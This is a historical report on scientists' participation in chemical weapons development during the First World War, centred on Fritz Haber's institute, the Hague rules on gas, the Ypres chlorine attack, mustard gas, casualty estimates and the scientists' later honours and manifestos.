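# Scientists and weapons development in the two world wars, 1915 to 1945

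## Science, law and the state in 1914

Between 1915 and 1945, scientists from universities and research institutes in Germany, Britain, France, the United States and Japan helped their governments develop poison gas, nerve agents, biological weapons and the atomic bomb. Most took part willingly, and some offered their services before the military asked. A minority refused, resigned, petitioned or campaigned in public.

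People still argue over this history, partly because the law has never settled how much responsibility scientists bear for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that now bans the possession and use of these weapons, allows research with limited quantities of poison. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, counts this as weapons research and cites reports that at least eighty countries have units doing it. He complains that nearly all the ethical debate has been about using such weapons rather than creating them. People also disagree more widely about whether restraint survives a real war. Before 1914, inventors such as Orville Wright hoped that their machines would make war too costly to fight. *Arms control over emerging technologies* (2019), an article from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discusses the later doubt that a country at war,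 even a democracy, can keep to its principles about weapons.

In this report, dual-use research means research whose results can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Weapons research means work intended to create or improve a weapon. The difference is the intention, so a line of experiments can become weapons research even if the experiments themselves stay the same. Dissent means any opposition by a scientist to weapons work, open or private, including refusing, resigning, petitioning, warning officials and campaigning.

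It also helps to distinguish the stages of a weapon. Research establishes that a substance or reaction has some effect. Development turns the finding into something that soldiers can transport and fire, and production makes it in quantity, usually in a factory. Commanders and politicians decide whether to use it. Schummer insists on separating use from the earlier stages, because a commander who uses a weapon once has done something different from a chemist who creates one that any army may use later. Work on protection (masks, filters, vaccines, treatment) was often innocent, but Schummer points out that a good gas mask also let assault troops advance into ground that their own side had just poisoned.

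### Laboratories, factories and arsenals

Scientists in 1914 had some reason to think their profession stood above national quarrels. The academies of Europe had been meeting in an international association since 1900, the Nobel Prizes dated from 1901, and physicists from several countries had gathered at the first Solvay Conference in Brussels in 1911. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Science and Technology* describes how quickly this international cooperation collapsed once the war began.

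Germany led the world in chemistry, and its strength rested on professors who both taught and did research. State and industry founded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society in 1911 to give outstanding scientists their own institutes, where they would not have to teach, on the model of the Pasteur Institute in Paris and the Physical-Technical Reich Institute in Berlin, according to the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *The Birth of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*. The Kaiser was its patron, and industry and banks supplied most of the money. Its first two institutes opened in October 1912 at Dahlem in Berlin, one for chemistry and the other for physical chemistry and electrochemistry. The banker Leopold Koppel funded the second, and Fritz Haber, a physical chemist with close ties to industry, directed it. Haber's institute had fewer than twenty employees when the war began.

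Emil Fischer, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1902, did much to shape the programme of these civilian institutes. The historian Jeffrey Allan Johnson argues in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017) that Fischer intended them from the start both to pursue fundamental problems and to find domestic substitutes for materials that Germany had to import. The work on substitutes needed very little adjustment in wartime.

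The dye industry mattered at least as much. About half a dozen large German firms, grouped in two alliances, made almost ninety per cent of the world's synthetic dyes. The largest together employed around a thousand chemists on dyes and drugs alone. These chemists synthesised and tested thousands of compounds, and some firms had their own facilities for testing the effects of drugs on the body. The firms already handled dangerous substances in bulk. Chlorine was used to disinfect city water, phosgene was an intermediate in making dyes, and arsenic compounds had recently become the first effective drugs against syphilis. Nobody had planned a military purpose for these substances. Johnson calls this unplanned dual use, and it gave Germany an advantage that its generals had not noticed.

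Armies had only weak permanent links with laboratories. Every major power had arsenals, powder factories and proving grounds with a few scientists on the staff, and bought some munitions from private firms. In Berlin, a Mechanical and Technical Research Institute had connected science with the military since 1871, and it employed eighty-three people by the end of the century. But armies valued engineers far more than scientists. Katzir (2014), in *The mobilization of science for World War One*, notes that armies did not regard scientists as useful even when preparing for future wars. Industry also expected little from the army. When the Prussian War Ministry asked the leading dye companies to make explosives in August 1914, they declined because their plants lacked the safeguards that insurers required. They agreed to supply nitrates, and otherwise expected to sell the army dye for its uniforms.

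Haber later compared the pre-war relationship between the army, science and industry to a shared house. The general lived on the best floor and greeted the scholar politely, but went through the industrialist when he wanted something.

### Ammonia: fertiliser and explosives

The Haber-Bosch process is the clearest case of a dual-use technology in this period. It makes ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure and over a catalyst. Haber worked out the science with Robert Le Rossignol, and Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch at the chemical company BASF had turned it into an industrial process by 1912. Ammonia is a raw material for fertiliser and, when oxidised to nitric acid, for explosives.

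Germany had until then depended on Chilean saltpetre, a natural nitrate shipped across the Atlantic, for both explosives and fertiliser. The British blockade cut off the supply, and the army, which had planned for a short war, was soon using shells faster than its stocks could support. In August 1914 the War Ministry created a War Raw Materials Department under the industrialist Walther Rathenau. Haber, who had volunteered that same month, worked with the department, and he and Fischer pushed the ammonia process through against competing methods. Large-scale production in 1915 freed the German munitions industry from imported nitrate, according to 1914-1918-online's *Science and Technology (Germany)*. Military demand left hardly any ammonia for fertiliser, even as the blockade was making food scarce.

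Germany could not have fought on for years without some domestic source of nitrates. Historians commonly add that without the process the German army would have run out of munitions in 1915, but the exact date is uncertain because there were rival methods of making nitrates.

Haber's original work on ammonia was not weapons research, though. The process met a real agricultural need, and still does. A substitute for saltpetre also had obvious value to a country that might face a blockade, and the scientists involved surely knew it. In 1914 the customer changed from agriculture to the military. Refusing to do weapons research would therefore not by itself have kept a chemist's results out of the war.

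### What the Hague Conventions prohibited

Before the war, governments had tried to limit the use of poison in warfare through rules agreed at two peace conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907. Scientists and officials later used the details of these rules to defend their actions.

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 29 July 1899 was the rule aimed directly at gas. Its parties promised not to fire projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". A state could therefore study, manufacture and store gas shells without breaking it. The declaration applied only in wars between parties, and ceased to apply if a non-party joined either side.

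The *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Germany, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Belgium ratified the declaration on 4 September 1900, and that Britain acceded on 30 August 1907. The declaration therefore bound all the armies facing each other in Belgium in April 1915. The United States is not on the list, so by the declaration's own wording it ceased to bind them no later than April 1917, when the Americans entered the war.

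Article 23 of the regulations annexed to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) contains a broader prohibition. It forbids "poison or poisoned weapons", and also arms, projectiles or material "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". Schummer treats the poison ban as new in 1907, but the land-war convention of 1899 already contained it in almost the same words. The 1907 convention also had an escape clause, since it applied only if every belligerent was a party. But it left the 1899 convention in force between states that had signed that convention and not ratified the 1907 one. Its preamble also kept unforeseen cases under "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience".

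The 1899 declaration covered only "projectiles" whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gases. When the German army attacked with chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915, it released the gas from cylinders dug into its own trenches and let the wind carry it. Because no shells carried the gas, the attack did not breach the letter of the declaration. German lawyers also argued that a shell which scattered fragments as well as gas did not have gas as its "sole object". The French, who had used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, could have argued that the filling was a liquid at room temperature, not a gas.

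The cylinder argument works against the declaration but not against Article 23, whose ban on poison does not specify a means of delivery. Schummer concludes that the chlorine attack plainly violated that article. After the war, German writers therefore also argued that gas was not "poison", that it caused no unnecessary suffering, that the 1907 convention had not applied, and that France had broken the rules first. The legal historian Miloš Vec, also writing in Friedrich and colleagues, finds this defence inconsistent and questionable. The claim of reprisal is especially awkward, because a reprisal presupposes that a valid rule has been broken.

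It was unclear whether the ban on poison covered gas. Most lawyers who commented on the ban before 1915 had in mind wells, food and infected water pipes. Vec found very few who looked beyond these. One was Frantz Despagnet, a professor at Bordeaux, who in 1905 compared poisoning the air with poisoning water. In 1918 Antoine Pillet, a law professor at the Sorbonne with no motive to help Germany, concluded that Article 23 covered only liquid and solid poisons, because gas had its own declaration. Some jurists and soldiers held that military necessity could override any of these rules, and the German General Staff had published a version of that view in 1902.

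The Hague texts bound governments, and through them armies, but placed no duty on scientists. A chemist who developed a gas that his country then used unlawfully had broken no rule adopted at either conference.

### Chronology, 1914 to 1945

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1914 | War begins in Europe. Scientists start to volunteer for war work. |
| October 1914 | Ninety-three prominent Germans, many of them scientists and scholars, sign a manifesto defending their country's conduct. |
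| April 1915 | The German army releases chlorine near Ypres. |
| 1916–1917 | Haber's institute works almost entirely for the army and then passes under its command. |
| July 1917 | Germany introduces mustard gas. |
| June 1918 | The US Army forms its Chemical Warfare Service, which absorbs the civilian gas research programme. |
| June 1925 | Governments conclude the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but not their possession. |
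| 1936 | A German industrial chemist discovers tabun, the first nerve agent. Japan's army formally establishes the biological weapons unit later known as Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria. |
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin find the evidence for nuclear fission. |
| September 1939 | War begins again in Europe. |
| 1942 | The US Army takes charge of the atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. |
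| June–July 1945 | Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago write the Franck Report and sign the Szilard petition. |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |

### The surviving evidence

The records behind these dates are incomplete, and the gaps tend to concern how and when decisions were made. Nobody has found a document that gives the German command's precise motive for using gas at Ypres. Bretislav Friedrich and Jeremiah James, in their wartime history of Haber's institute for the collection by Friedrich and colleagues, established that it turned to gas research in the first half of 1915, but not exactly when or how. Some records were destroyed later. An air raid in April 1945 burned much of the Prussian army's archive at Potsdam, and Japanese personnel destroyed buildings and papers of Unit 731 as they withdrew that August.

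Newspapers do not fill the gap, because censors controlled them. Students working with Vec in Vienna read four Austro-Hungarian papers for the war years and found no mention of the first gas releases by Austria-Hungary, Britain or France.

Much of the surviving evidence is later testimony from people who had reputations to protect and sometimes feared prosecution. Haber's account of the legal question is typical. He told a committee of the German parliament in October 1923 that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, had apparently reviewed the lawfulness of gas himself and was convinced that his orders were sound. Falkenhayn may have done so, but he had died the year before and could not confirm it, and the account spared Haber a question that he said had never been his to answer. Letters from the time deserve more trust, at least about what their writers felt. Fischer wrote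 to a colleague on 14 October 1914 that he was giving up science to become a "chemist of war", years before Germany's defeat gave him any reason to justify himself.

Dissent is even harder to trace than participation. Laboratories that took on war work left budgets, staff lists and orders, but a chemist who quietly turned down an invitation may have left no record. Any count of refusals is therefore likely to be too low.

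## Fritz Haber's institute and German gas warfare, 1914 to 1918

Haber's institute in Dahlem is the best studied of the laboratories that took on war work, although only one fairly complete report of its poison gas research survives. Historians have pieced together the rest from letters, army papers and Allied inspectors' reports. Within about eighteen months, the small physical chemistry institute was working almost entirely for the army. Bretislav Friedrich and Jeremiah James, in the collection by Friedrich and colleagues, found no noticeable resistance to the change.

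### From substitute materials to irritant shells

Haber was eager to support the war from the start. In August 1914 he wrote to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius that Germans saw it as "our ethical duty to take down our enemies" and win a peace that would prevent another such war for generations. When the president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society met with his directors on 12 August to discuss how the war might affect their institutes, Haber was already busy with military matters and sent his deputy, Gerhard Just.

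The institute first contributed to the war by looking for ways to save scarce materials, work that did not involve gas. Just and his colleague Otto Sackur showed that a mixture made partly from crude oil could replace toluene as an antifreeze in engines, which freed about 400 tons of toluene a month for explosives. The group also worked on new explosives and propellants and, during the autumn and winter, on tear gases and other irritants. Each project led easily to the next, so nobody in 1914 had to decide that the institute should become a centre for poison gas.

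The army had meanwhile begun work on irritants without Haber. In September 1914 Max Bauer, an officer at the Supreme Army Command, was probably the first to suggest using chemicals against entrenched troops, and Falkenhayn set up a committee of officers, industrialists and scientists. Its members included Walther Nernst, a physical chemist and Haber's scientific rival, and Carl Duisberg, who ran the dye company Bayer. Industry had its own reasons to take part. An export ban and then the British blockade had cut the dye firms off from most of their foreign customers, as Jeffrey Allan Johnson points out in Friedrich and colleagues, and their plants stood partly idle. The firms had refused to make explosives, but they could make irritants with their existing equipment.

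In October 1914 German gunners fired shrapnel shells packed with a sneezing powder at Neuve-Chapelle in northern France, with no useful effect. Hans Tappen, a chemist whose brother served at the Supreme Army Command, then proposed filling artillery shells with a tear gas. On 31 January 1915 the army fired 18,000 of these at Russian troops near Bolimov in Poland, but the cold made them almost useless.

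Haber, Just and Sackur had been trying to improve on Tappen's filling with a compound that would work as both an irritant and a propellant. On 17 December 1914 the compound exploded in the laboratory. Sackur died of his wounds and Just lost his right hand. Haber had left the room shortly before. The institute dropped the compound and soon ended all significant work on explosives. Friedrich and James treat the accident as a turning point, after which gas research began, though they do not think the casualties alone explain the change.

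### Chlorine at Ypres

After these failures Falkenhayn lost patience with irritants and wanted substances that would put soldiers out of action permanently. Haber, who had by then joined the committee along with Fischer, proposed chlorine. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it would sink into trenches, and German factories already made it in bulk.

Haber would have preferred to deliver the gas by shell, but the army was short of shells, so he settled for cylinders. Johnson says this choice was also partly meant to stay technically within the Hague declaration. 1914-1918-online's *Haber, Fritz* (2017) instead has Falkenhayn approaching Haber and proposing the cylinders. Friedrich and James cite more detailed evidence for their version, but in either case Haber made the scheme work.

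A trial at the Wahn proving ground near Cologne in January 1915 was so dangerous that the army abandoned it and decided to test the gas in battle. Many senior officers disliked the idea. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would copy it and benefit from the prevailing westerly winds. The army chose Ypres partly because Berthold von Deimling, a general there, was willing to use gas. He later wrote that war was "self-defense that knows no rules".

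Haber joined the staff of Colonel Peterson, who commanded the new gas troops, and pressed the army to fill many of the officers' posts with scientists. The recruits included the physicists James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Hans Geiger and the chemist Otto Hahn. The units moved to the front in February disguised as "disinfection crews". On 2 April a small test cloud seriously injured Haber and Bauer. The troops prepared to attack seven times and called it off each time because of the wind.

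In the early evening of 22 April 1915, German troops opened gas cylinders along about six kilometres of front near the village of Langemarck. The French line broke and the German infantry advanced. The military historian Edward Spiers, writing in the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, reports that the Germans captured more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns, and held the ground for another two and a half years.

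Historians disagree about how much chlorine was released and from how many cylinders. Friedrich and James give 150 tons from 1,600 large and 4,130 small cylinders. Spiers gives the same total of 5,730 cylinders and almost the same weight, while Schummer gives 168 tons and "more than 2,000" cylinders. The lower tonnage seems more reliable because it comes with an exact count of the cylinders.

The number of dead is much less certain. Friedrich and James report about 1,000 killed and 5,000 injured, while Schummer writes of hundreds of dead and probably thousands of wounded. Allied propaganda claimed 5,000 killed. The historian Ulf Schmidt, writing in the same collection as Spiers, notes that scholars generally regard the propaganda figures as exaggerated. He adds that Piet Chielens of the In Flanders Fields Museum at Ypres has suggested a total well below the usual estimates.

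Falkenhayn wanted a diversion to hide the movement of troops to Galicia, on the eastern front. He had not expected a breakthrough and had no reserves ready to exploit the gap. Haber complained afterwards that Germany would have won if the army had launched a full offensive "instead of the experiment at Ypres". Harold Hartley, a chemist who became a senior British gas officer, also thought the Germans had wasted their surprise, but he blamed the gas attack itself as well as the lack of reserves. They had picked a gas that was fairly easy to protect against and used too little of it on too narrow a front, and the British had protection within three weeks. When the Germans released more chlorine on 24 April, Canadian troops with improvised protection gave up only a little ground.

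Events on the eastern front also count against Haber's claim. On 31 May the gas troops attacked Russian soldiers who had almost no protection. Vladimir Ipatieff, the chemist who ran much of Russia's chemical war effort, claimed that the gas poisoned seven to eight thousand men in one night and killed most of them. Historians dispute the Russian figures, but the losses were heavy, and they did not force Russia out of the war.

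The Kaiser promoted Haber from staff sergeant to captain, a rare honour for a reservist of Jewish descent. Haber's wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, killed herself soon after the attack, for reasons historians still argue about.

### The institute under the army

At the end of April 1915 the Supreme Army Command asked Haber to develop protection against gas, since the Allies would obviously retaliate with gas. The institute's expansion therefore officially began with defence. By the end of that year more than half of its spending was for military work, and from February 1916 it worked almost exclusively for the army, which paid all its costs and installed an officer to manage the budget.

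In October 1916 Haber's institute had 77 chemists, pharmacists and engineers and just over a hundred support staff. By September 1917 it employed about 1,500 people, roughly 150 of them scientists and engineers, and by the end of the war about 2,000. Women made up most of the support staff. *The Scientist as Expert* (Szöllösi-Janze, 2017) puts the institute's budget in September 1917 at fifty times its peacetime level. The institute filled its grounds with barracks and animal kennels, took over rooms in the neighbouring institutes and rented space in a weaving school. Lise Meitner, a physicist at the institute for chemistry next door, complained that Haber's people treated her colleagues "like conquered territory".

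Szöllösi-Janze counts nine departments at the institute, six offensive and three defensive, whereas Friedrich and James count ten. Reginald Herzog supervised the testing of gas masks, Hans Pick worked on the chemistry of protection and Herbert Freundlich oversaw the testing of filters. Offensive and defensive work overlapped in Friedrich Kerschbaum's department, which analysed enemy gases and also searched for new German ones. Heinrich Wieland's chemists made new poisons in the laboratory, and Ferdinand Flury tested them on animals. Flury's group promoted a rule relating death to a gas's concentration and the length of exposure. Officials later used the rule to help set limits for hazardous substances in civilian life. Other departments checked the quality of factory deliveries and studied how smoke passed through filters.

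The Kaiser Wilhelm Society and the Koppel Foundation remained formally responsible for the institute until the army took command, and they made only muted complaints about its new purpose. Koppel's company, the Auergesellschaft, was by then making the army's masks. Friedrich and James date the transfer to early 1917, when Haber's office in the War Ministry became an independent department and took control of the institute. Szöllösi-Janze dates it to 1916. The difference may come from a letter in which Haber explained the plan to the minister of education, which Friedrich and James date to January 1916 but cite in connection with the events of 1917. The letter shows that Haber expected to give up little. The institute would keep its name, its staff would join the military administration, and he would stay on as scientific director.

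Haber's institute produced little new chemistry. Haber told Allied investigators after the war that chemists had already made and studied every important war gas before 1914, and that his institute had made "no systematic progress". Richard Willstätter, the chemist who developed the first German mask filters, told them he had not considered the institute's search for new compounds particularly serious. Both men had reason to play down their work to the victors, but later historians have mostly reached the same judgment. It also fits Johnson's finding that the dye firms had far more chemists and did much of the synthesis and testing themselves. About 1,000 German scientists worked on gas by the end of the war, and Bayer alone employed 200 chemists, more than Haber did.

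Szöllösi-Janze argues that Haber was important because he knew how industrialists, professors and officials talked, and could turn a general's vague demand into a laboratory task and then a factory order. No institution did this job in 1914. Haber filled the gap by directing the institute, holding an army commission, advising the gas troops at the front, and running the ministry office that dealt with the chemical firms. If this is right, it is harder to argue that any competent chemist could have taken his place. Germany had many people who knew about chlorine, but very few who could persuade a reluctant army to use it and then arrange the supply.

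The younger scientists needed little persuading. Many were already in uniform, and Szöllösi-Janze describes them as readily swapping the boredom of the trenches for the excitement of expert work. After Ypres, their status also rose quickly. Some took considerable risks. Franck and Hahn, for example, entered the institute's test chambers to find out whether masks worked against phosgene, a much more poisonous gas than chlorine. Scientists could refuse to take part, and the physicist Max Born turned down every offer to work on gas and developed radio equipment for aircraft instead.

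### How masks and gases drove each other on

The British government hesitated before retaliating for the German gas attack at Ypres. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, did not want to "fall to the level of the degraded Germans" without asking the cabinet, which took several meetings to agree. He sent the physiologist John Scott Haldane and the chemist Herbert Baker to France, where they identified the gas as chlorine using a school laboratory. When they returned, Kitchener told Baker to do his "damnedest" to let Britain retaliate soon. The government opened a large testing ground at Porton Down in Wiltshire in 1916. By the end of the war, researchers there had examined 147 toxic substances.

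The French decided within hours of the German attack to retaliate with gas, and the generals hardly consulted the politicians. According to Olivier Lepick's account in Friedrich and colleagues, the government thought the attack had released France from its obligations under the Hague agreements. By the end of April 1915 a committee of soldiers and scientists was at work, and chemists in the Paris laboratories, including Charles Moureu, led the research on offensive gases. The main obstacle was industrial, because France had depended on Germany for liquid chlorine and had to buy it from Britain while it built its own plants. The French also ordered a limited number of lethal gas shells in June 1915, but held them back because firing them would have openly broken the 1899 declaration. They abandoned this restraint at Verdun in February 1916.

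Britain's first gas attack came at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. General Douglas Haig thought the infantry should not attack without gas. The troops had about 5,500 cylinders ready, but the air was almost still. The cloud helped the advance on the right, but elsewhere it hung around the British trenches or drifted back into them. The British did not break through, and in the first three days they suffered 2,639 casualties from their own gas, seven of them fatal.

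The delay between one side's innovation and the other side's copy varied a good deal:

| Weapon | First use | Copied by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine cloud | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915; France, February 1916 |
| Shells with phosgene or a close relative | France, February 1916 | Germany, March 1916 |
| Massed projectors (simple mortars that fired drums of gas together) | Britain, April 1917 | Germany, October 1917 |
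| Mustard gas | Germany, July 1917 | France, June 1918; Britain, September 1918 |

Most of these dates come from Johnson. They show that Germany did not always lead, and that the Allies took longest where they lacked factories. The Allies rarely had trouble identifying what the enemy had used.

Protection improved alongside the weapons. British soldiers began with cotton pads soaked in chemicals, and in June 1915 the army issued 2.5 million treated flannel hoods. It treated later hoods to protect against phosgene before the Germans first used that gas on British troops in December 1915. By January 1917 every British soldier had the small box respirator, a mask with a hose to a separate filter. German troops received their first complete masks in September 1915, and all German troops on the western front had them by the end of January 1916.

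A good mask gave the other side a reason to look for a way to defeat it. The institute's chemists turned to arsenic compounds that were supposed to pass through Allied filters and make soldiers tear off their masks, exposing them to a lethal gas fired at the same time. German gunners fired great numbers of shells containing these compounds from July 1917, but they caused few casualties because the British respirator held back most of the irritant. The scientists who designed German filters worked in the same network as those looking for ways through Allied ones, and each group's results were useful to the other, so it makes little sense to call the institute's mask work purely protective.

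### Mustard gas and Haber's warning

Mustard gas also defeated the mask, because it burns and blisters the skin through clothing, usually hours after contact. Despite its name, it is an oily liquid. Chemists had known the compound since the nineteenth century. The Germans called it Lost, after Wilhelm Lommel and Wilhelm Steinkopf, the chemists who had worked on it for Haber.

German guns first fired mustard gas near Ypres on the night of 12 July 1917. Officers woke Hartley early the next morning to report a new kind of shell that burst with a "plop". He found some unexploded ones the day after, and his colleagues identified the substance by 16 July after comparing the contents with the entry in Beilstein, the standard handbook of organic compounds. In three weeks the gas caused 14,276 British casualties and nearly 500 deaths.

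The Allies identified mustard gas quickly but took much longer to produce it. Historians differ on when the French succeeded. Spiers writes that they acquired mustard gas shells in March 1918, Johnson that they used the gas from June, and Friedrich and James that French production began in July. June seems the most likely date for the first French use, about eleven months after the German attack.

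At a meeting in 1917 with General Erich Ludendorff, who by then largely directed the German war effort, Haber opposed the use of mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year. He warned that after that the Allies would have it too and Germany's position would be "hopeless", because the only effective defence was to give the troops protective suits or replace their contaminated uniforms, and Germany had too little rubber and cloth for either. The German army used the gas anyway, and the war lasted another sixteen months.

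The surviving account does not support the claim, sometimes made, that this warning showed moral restraint. Haber did not object to burning and blinding soldiers. His institute had helped to develop the weapon, and he would have accepted it if it could bring victory in time. Still, he understood the arms race better than the generals did, and he warned them at the time.

### Haber's defence before the Reichstag committee

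Haber explained his part in gas warfare in lectures between 1920 and 1923, including his testimony to the parliamentary committee that investigated Germany's conduct of the war, and never apologised. He left the question of law to Falkenhayn, but he also repeated the German lawyers' argument that cylinders and mixed shells fell outside the Hague declaration.

Haber also argued that France had begun chemical warfare with its tear-gas grenades. They had little effect, but he maintained that they had the same purpose as the chlorine at Ypres, which was to drive soldiers out of their positions. The committee agreed. It concluded that both sides had silently treated the Hague conventions as obsolete, since no government had protested against the use of gas, and that the first obvious breach was in any case French. The claim about protests was false. Lepick cites a French government statement to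 foreign countries of 2 June 1915 that denounced the German attacks as a violation of treaties Germany had signed.

Haber defended gas largely by arguing that modern weapons succeed by breaking the enemy's nerve. He held that gas did this especially well because its effects kept changing, whereas soldiers got used to shelling. He also claimed that gas separated disciplined troops from what he called an inferior mass who would abandon their posts. Szöllösi-Janze describes this as social Darwinism. Haber added that gas was humane and could shorten the war, a claim that chemists in several countries took up in the 1920s.

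Haber's own warning to Ludendorff contradicts that last claim. Gas could shorten the war only if Germany won before the enemy learned to make gas and protect against it. The British gas attack at Loos in September 1915 showed that this took about five months, yet Haber went on developing gases for three more years. In his defence, Germany could not by then have safely stopped using gas unless its enemies did too, and its soldiers needed masks whatever he did. But he had done more than anyone to create this situation.

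Haber's more personal reason was patriotism, summed up in his maxim "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland". Schummer replies that a duty to one's own country is not a moral duty, because morality must be impartial between countries. Szöllösi-Janze doubts that patriotism explains enough, since nearly all German scientists were patriots and few of them did what Haber did. She gives more weight to power and intellectual challenge. In 1919 Haber wrote to Duisberg that gas had turned war from a game of checkers into chess. In August 1933, with his career in ruins, he recalled that he had been "one of the mightiest men in Germany". Her reading is persuasive, although Haber was bitter and looking back when he made the remark about power, which survives only in someone else's memoirs.

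### What gas achieved, and how many it killed

Gas gave neither side a decisive advantage. Haber's son Lutz, an economic historian who wrote a standard account of the gas war, called gas a failure. Spiers accepts that it won no campaign, but regards it as an effective means of harassment. Soldiers who wore masks for hours grew tired and could hardly see or give orders. "The mask makes you only half a man," a British officer wrote. A German commander reported during the battle of Arras in 1917 that his men's respirators worked perfectly, but that gas had disabled so many horses that the guns ran short of ammunition.

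Spiers also points out that every army used more gas each year and planned to use still more in 1919. This is limited evidence that gas worked, because an army might also have kept buying it for fear of falling behind. Johnson found that Germany's heavy use of gas shells late in the war partly reflected a shortage of high explosive. The scale of that use is uncertain. Spiers estimates that about half of German artillery ammunition contained chemicals by the armistice, but 1914-1918-online puts the share at almost 30 per cent and Johnson at more than a quarter.

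Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of more than three. Augustin Prentiss, an American chemical warfare officer, calculated in 1937 that gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million. Schummer gives about 300,000 killed and one million injured, though he calls these numbers questionable and explains why nobody can do much better:

- Many shells held explosive as well as gas, so doctors often could not tell which had killed a man.
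- Some gases killed after days or weeks, and mustard gas could cause fatal cancer years later.
- Men whom gas had weakened died of tuberculosis, typhus and other diseases, and the hospitals may have recorded only the disease.
- Overworked medical staff had neither the time nor the knowledge to establish the cause of every death.
- Records are poor for eastern and southern Europe and the Middle East, where fewer soldiers had masks.

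Most of these problems would make a count based on medical records too low, so Prentiss's figure may well be an underestimate. That does not make 300,000 right, and Schummer does not explain how anyone arrived at it. The British records are better than most. Casualty clearing stations admitted 160,970 gas cases between July 1917 and November 1918, more than three-quarters of them from mustard gas. Of all those admitted, 1,859 died, or just over one per cent, but this leaves out anyone who died before reaching a station or after leaving it.

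On any of these estimates, gas caused only about one to three per cent of the nine or ten million military deaths. Schummer thinks shells probably killed more than five million soldiers. Haber's work on ammonia, which kept the German guns supplied with explosive, therefore probably contributed to many more deaths than his work on gas.

### Honours for the gas chemists

In August 1919 Haber fled to Switzerland, afraid that the Allies would try him as a war criminal. His name was on their list, but they later removed it. That autumn he learned that he had won the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the synthesis of ammonia. Critics at the time called it a prize for chemical warfare.

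Several of his colleagues also won Nobel Prizes. Nernst won the chemistry prize for 1920, Franck and Hertz shared the physics prize for 1925, Wieland won the chemistry prize for 1927, and Hahn won it for 1944. Willstätter had already won in 1915. None of the prizes was for work on gas. Wieland's, for example, was for his study of bile acids, which he had begun before the war. The prizes show that gas work did no lasting harm to a scientist's standing. Schummer criticizes the whole profession for this, and names the chemist Hermann Staudinger as one of the few who openly objected.

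Allied chemists who worked on gas did just as well after the war. William Pope, who had worked on mustard gas in Britain, received a knighthood. Chemists from the Allied countries founded the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry in 1919 and kept the Germans out for most of the next decade. They chose Moureu as its first president and Pope as its second. France still has monuments to Moureu and Victor Grignard, another leading gas chemist. James Conant, who had made his name in the American work on mustard gas, became president of Harvard and later advised his government on nuclear weapons.

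Haber's old institute has carried his name since 1952. The Max Planck Society, which now runs it, describes the naming as redress for the Nazis' treatment of him. A plaque on the building refers to both the bright and the dark sides of his career.

### Pest control and Zyklon B

Haber was already looking for peacetime uses for gas during the war. The blockade had left Germans hungry, and insects were spoiling grain in mills and stores. He sent soldiers with experience of poison gas to fumigate the buildings, region by region. On 11 November 1918, the day of the armistice, he told officers at the War Ministry that he wanted to turn "the means of extermination into sources of new prosperity".

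He meant this, but it also gave him cover for military research. Haber expected the victors to forbid such research, and he arranged for his pharmacological department to move to a government institute for agriculture and forestry, where it became a laboratory for "physiological zoology". Szöllösi-Janze found that the German army secretly paid for its work. The laboratory tested poisons for use against both insects and people, and an outsider would have had trouble telling the two programmes apart.

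Within this network of military and civilian institutions, scientists developed ways of handling cyanide that let fumigators use it without poisoning themselves. One of the products was Zyklon B. Schummer writes that a research facility developed it in 1922 under Haber's supervision. Szöllösi-Janze describes Haber more loosely as the organiser of the network that produced it, and thinks he could not have imagined its later use. The chemists had made it as a pesticide, and fumigators used it as one for years.

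Haber resigned as director in 1933 in protest at the dismissal of Jewish staff, left Germany, and died in Basel in January 1934. Less than ten years later the SS was using Zyklon B to murder Jews in the gas chambers of the extermination camps.

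## Manifestos and refusals during the First World War

Haber and many of his colleagues defended Germany's war in print months before the first chlorine attack. Far fewer scientists criticised the war, refused to work for it, or objected to gas in particular. They mostly acted alone, with almost no support from their profession.

### The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three

On 4 October 1914 German newspapers published an appeal "To the Civilized World", in which ninety-three artists, writers and scholars protested against foreign reports of German atrocities in Belgium. The introduction to an English translation, *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three* (1914), names the classicist Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff as the author. He signed it, but historians usually credit the playwright Ludwig Fulda with drafting it.

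1914-1918-online counts fifteen natural scientists among the signatories. They included Haber, Fischer, Nernst and Willstätter, who all later worked on gas or on protection against it, as well as the physicists Max Planck and Wilhelm Röntgen. Seven professors of medicine also signed. The historian Roy MacLeod finds that twelve of these scientists and doctors had already won a Nobel Prize or later did. He writes that this was true of every chemist who signed, but Karl Engler of Karlsruhe signed and never won.

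The signatories made six denials, each beginning "It is not true", and three of them were about Belgium. They claimed that France and Britain had been about to violate Belgian neutrality with Belgium's agreement, and that Germany had only moved first. They claimed that German soldiers had harmed no Belgian citizen except in "the most desperate self-defense". They wrote that the troops at Louvain had reluctantly fired on part of the city because its inhabitants had attacked them. They praised the soldiers for saving the town hall but did not mention the university library, which the troops had burned.

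Most of the manifesto's claims were false. Historians have since estimated that the German army killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months of the war, and have found no evidence of the organised civilian attacks that the army gave as its reason. A chemist in Berlin could not have checked any of this in October 1914. The signatories still pledged their "names" and their "honor" that the claims were true, asking foreign colleagues to trust them because of who they were.

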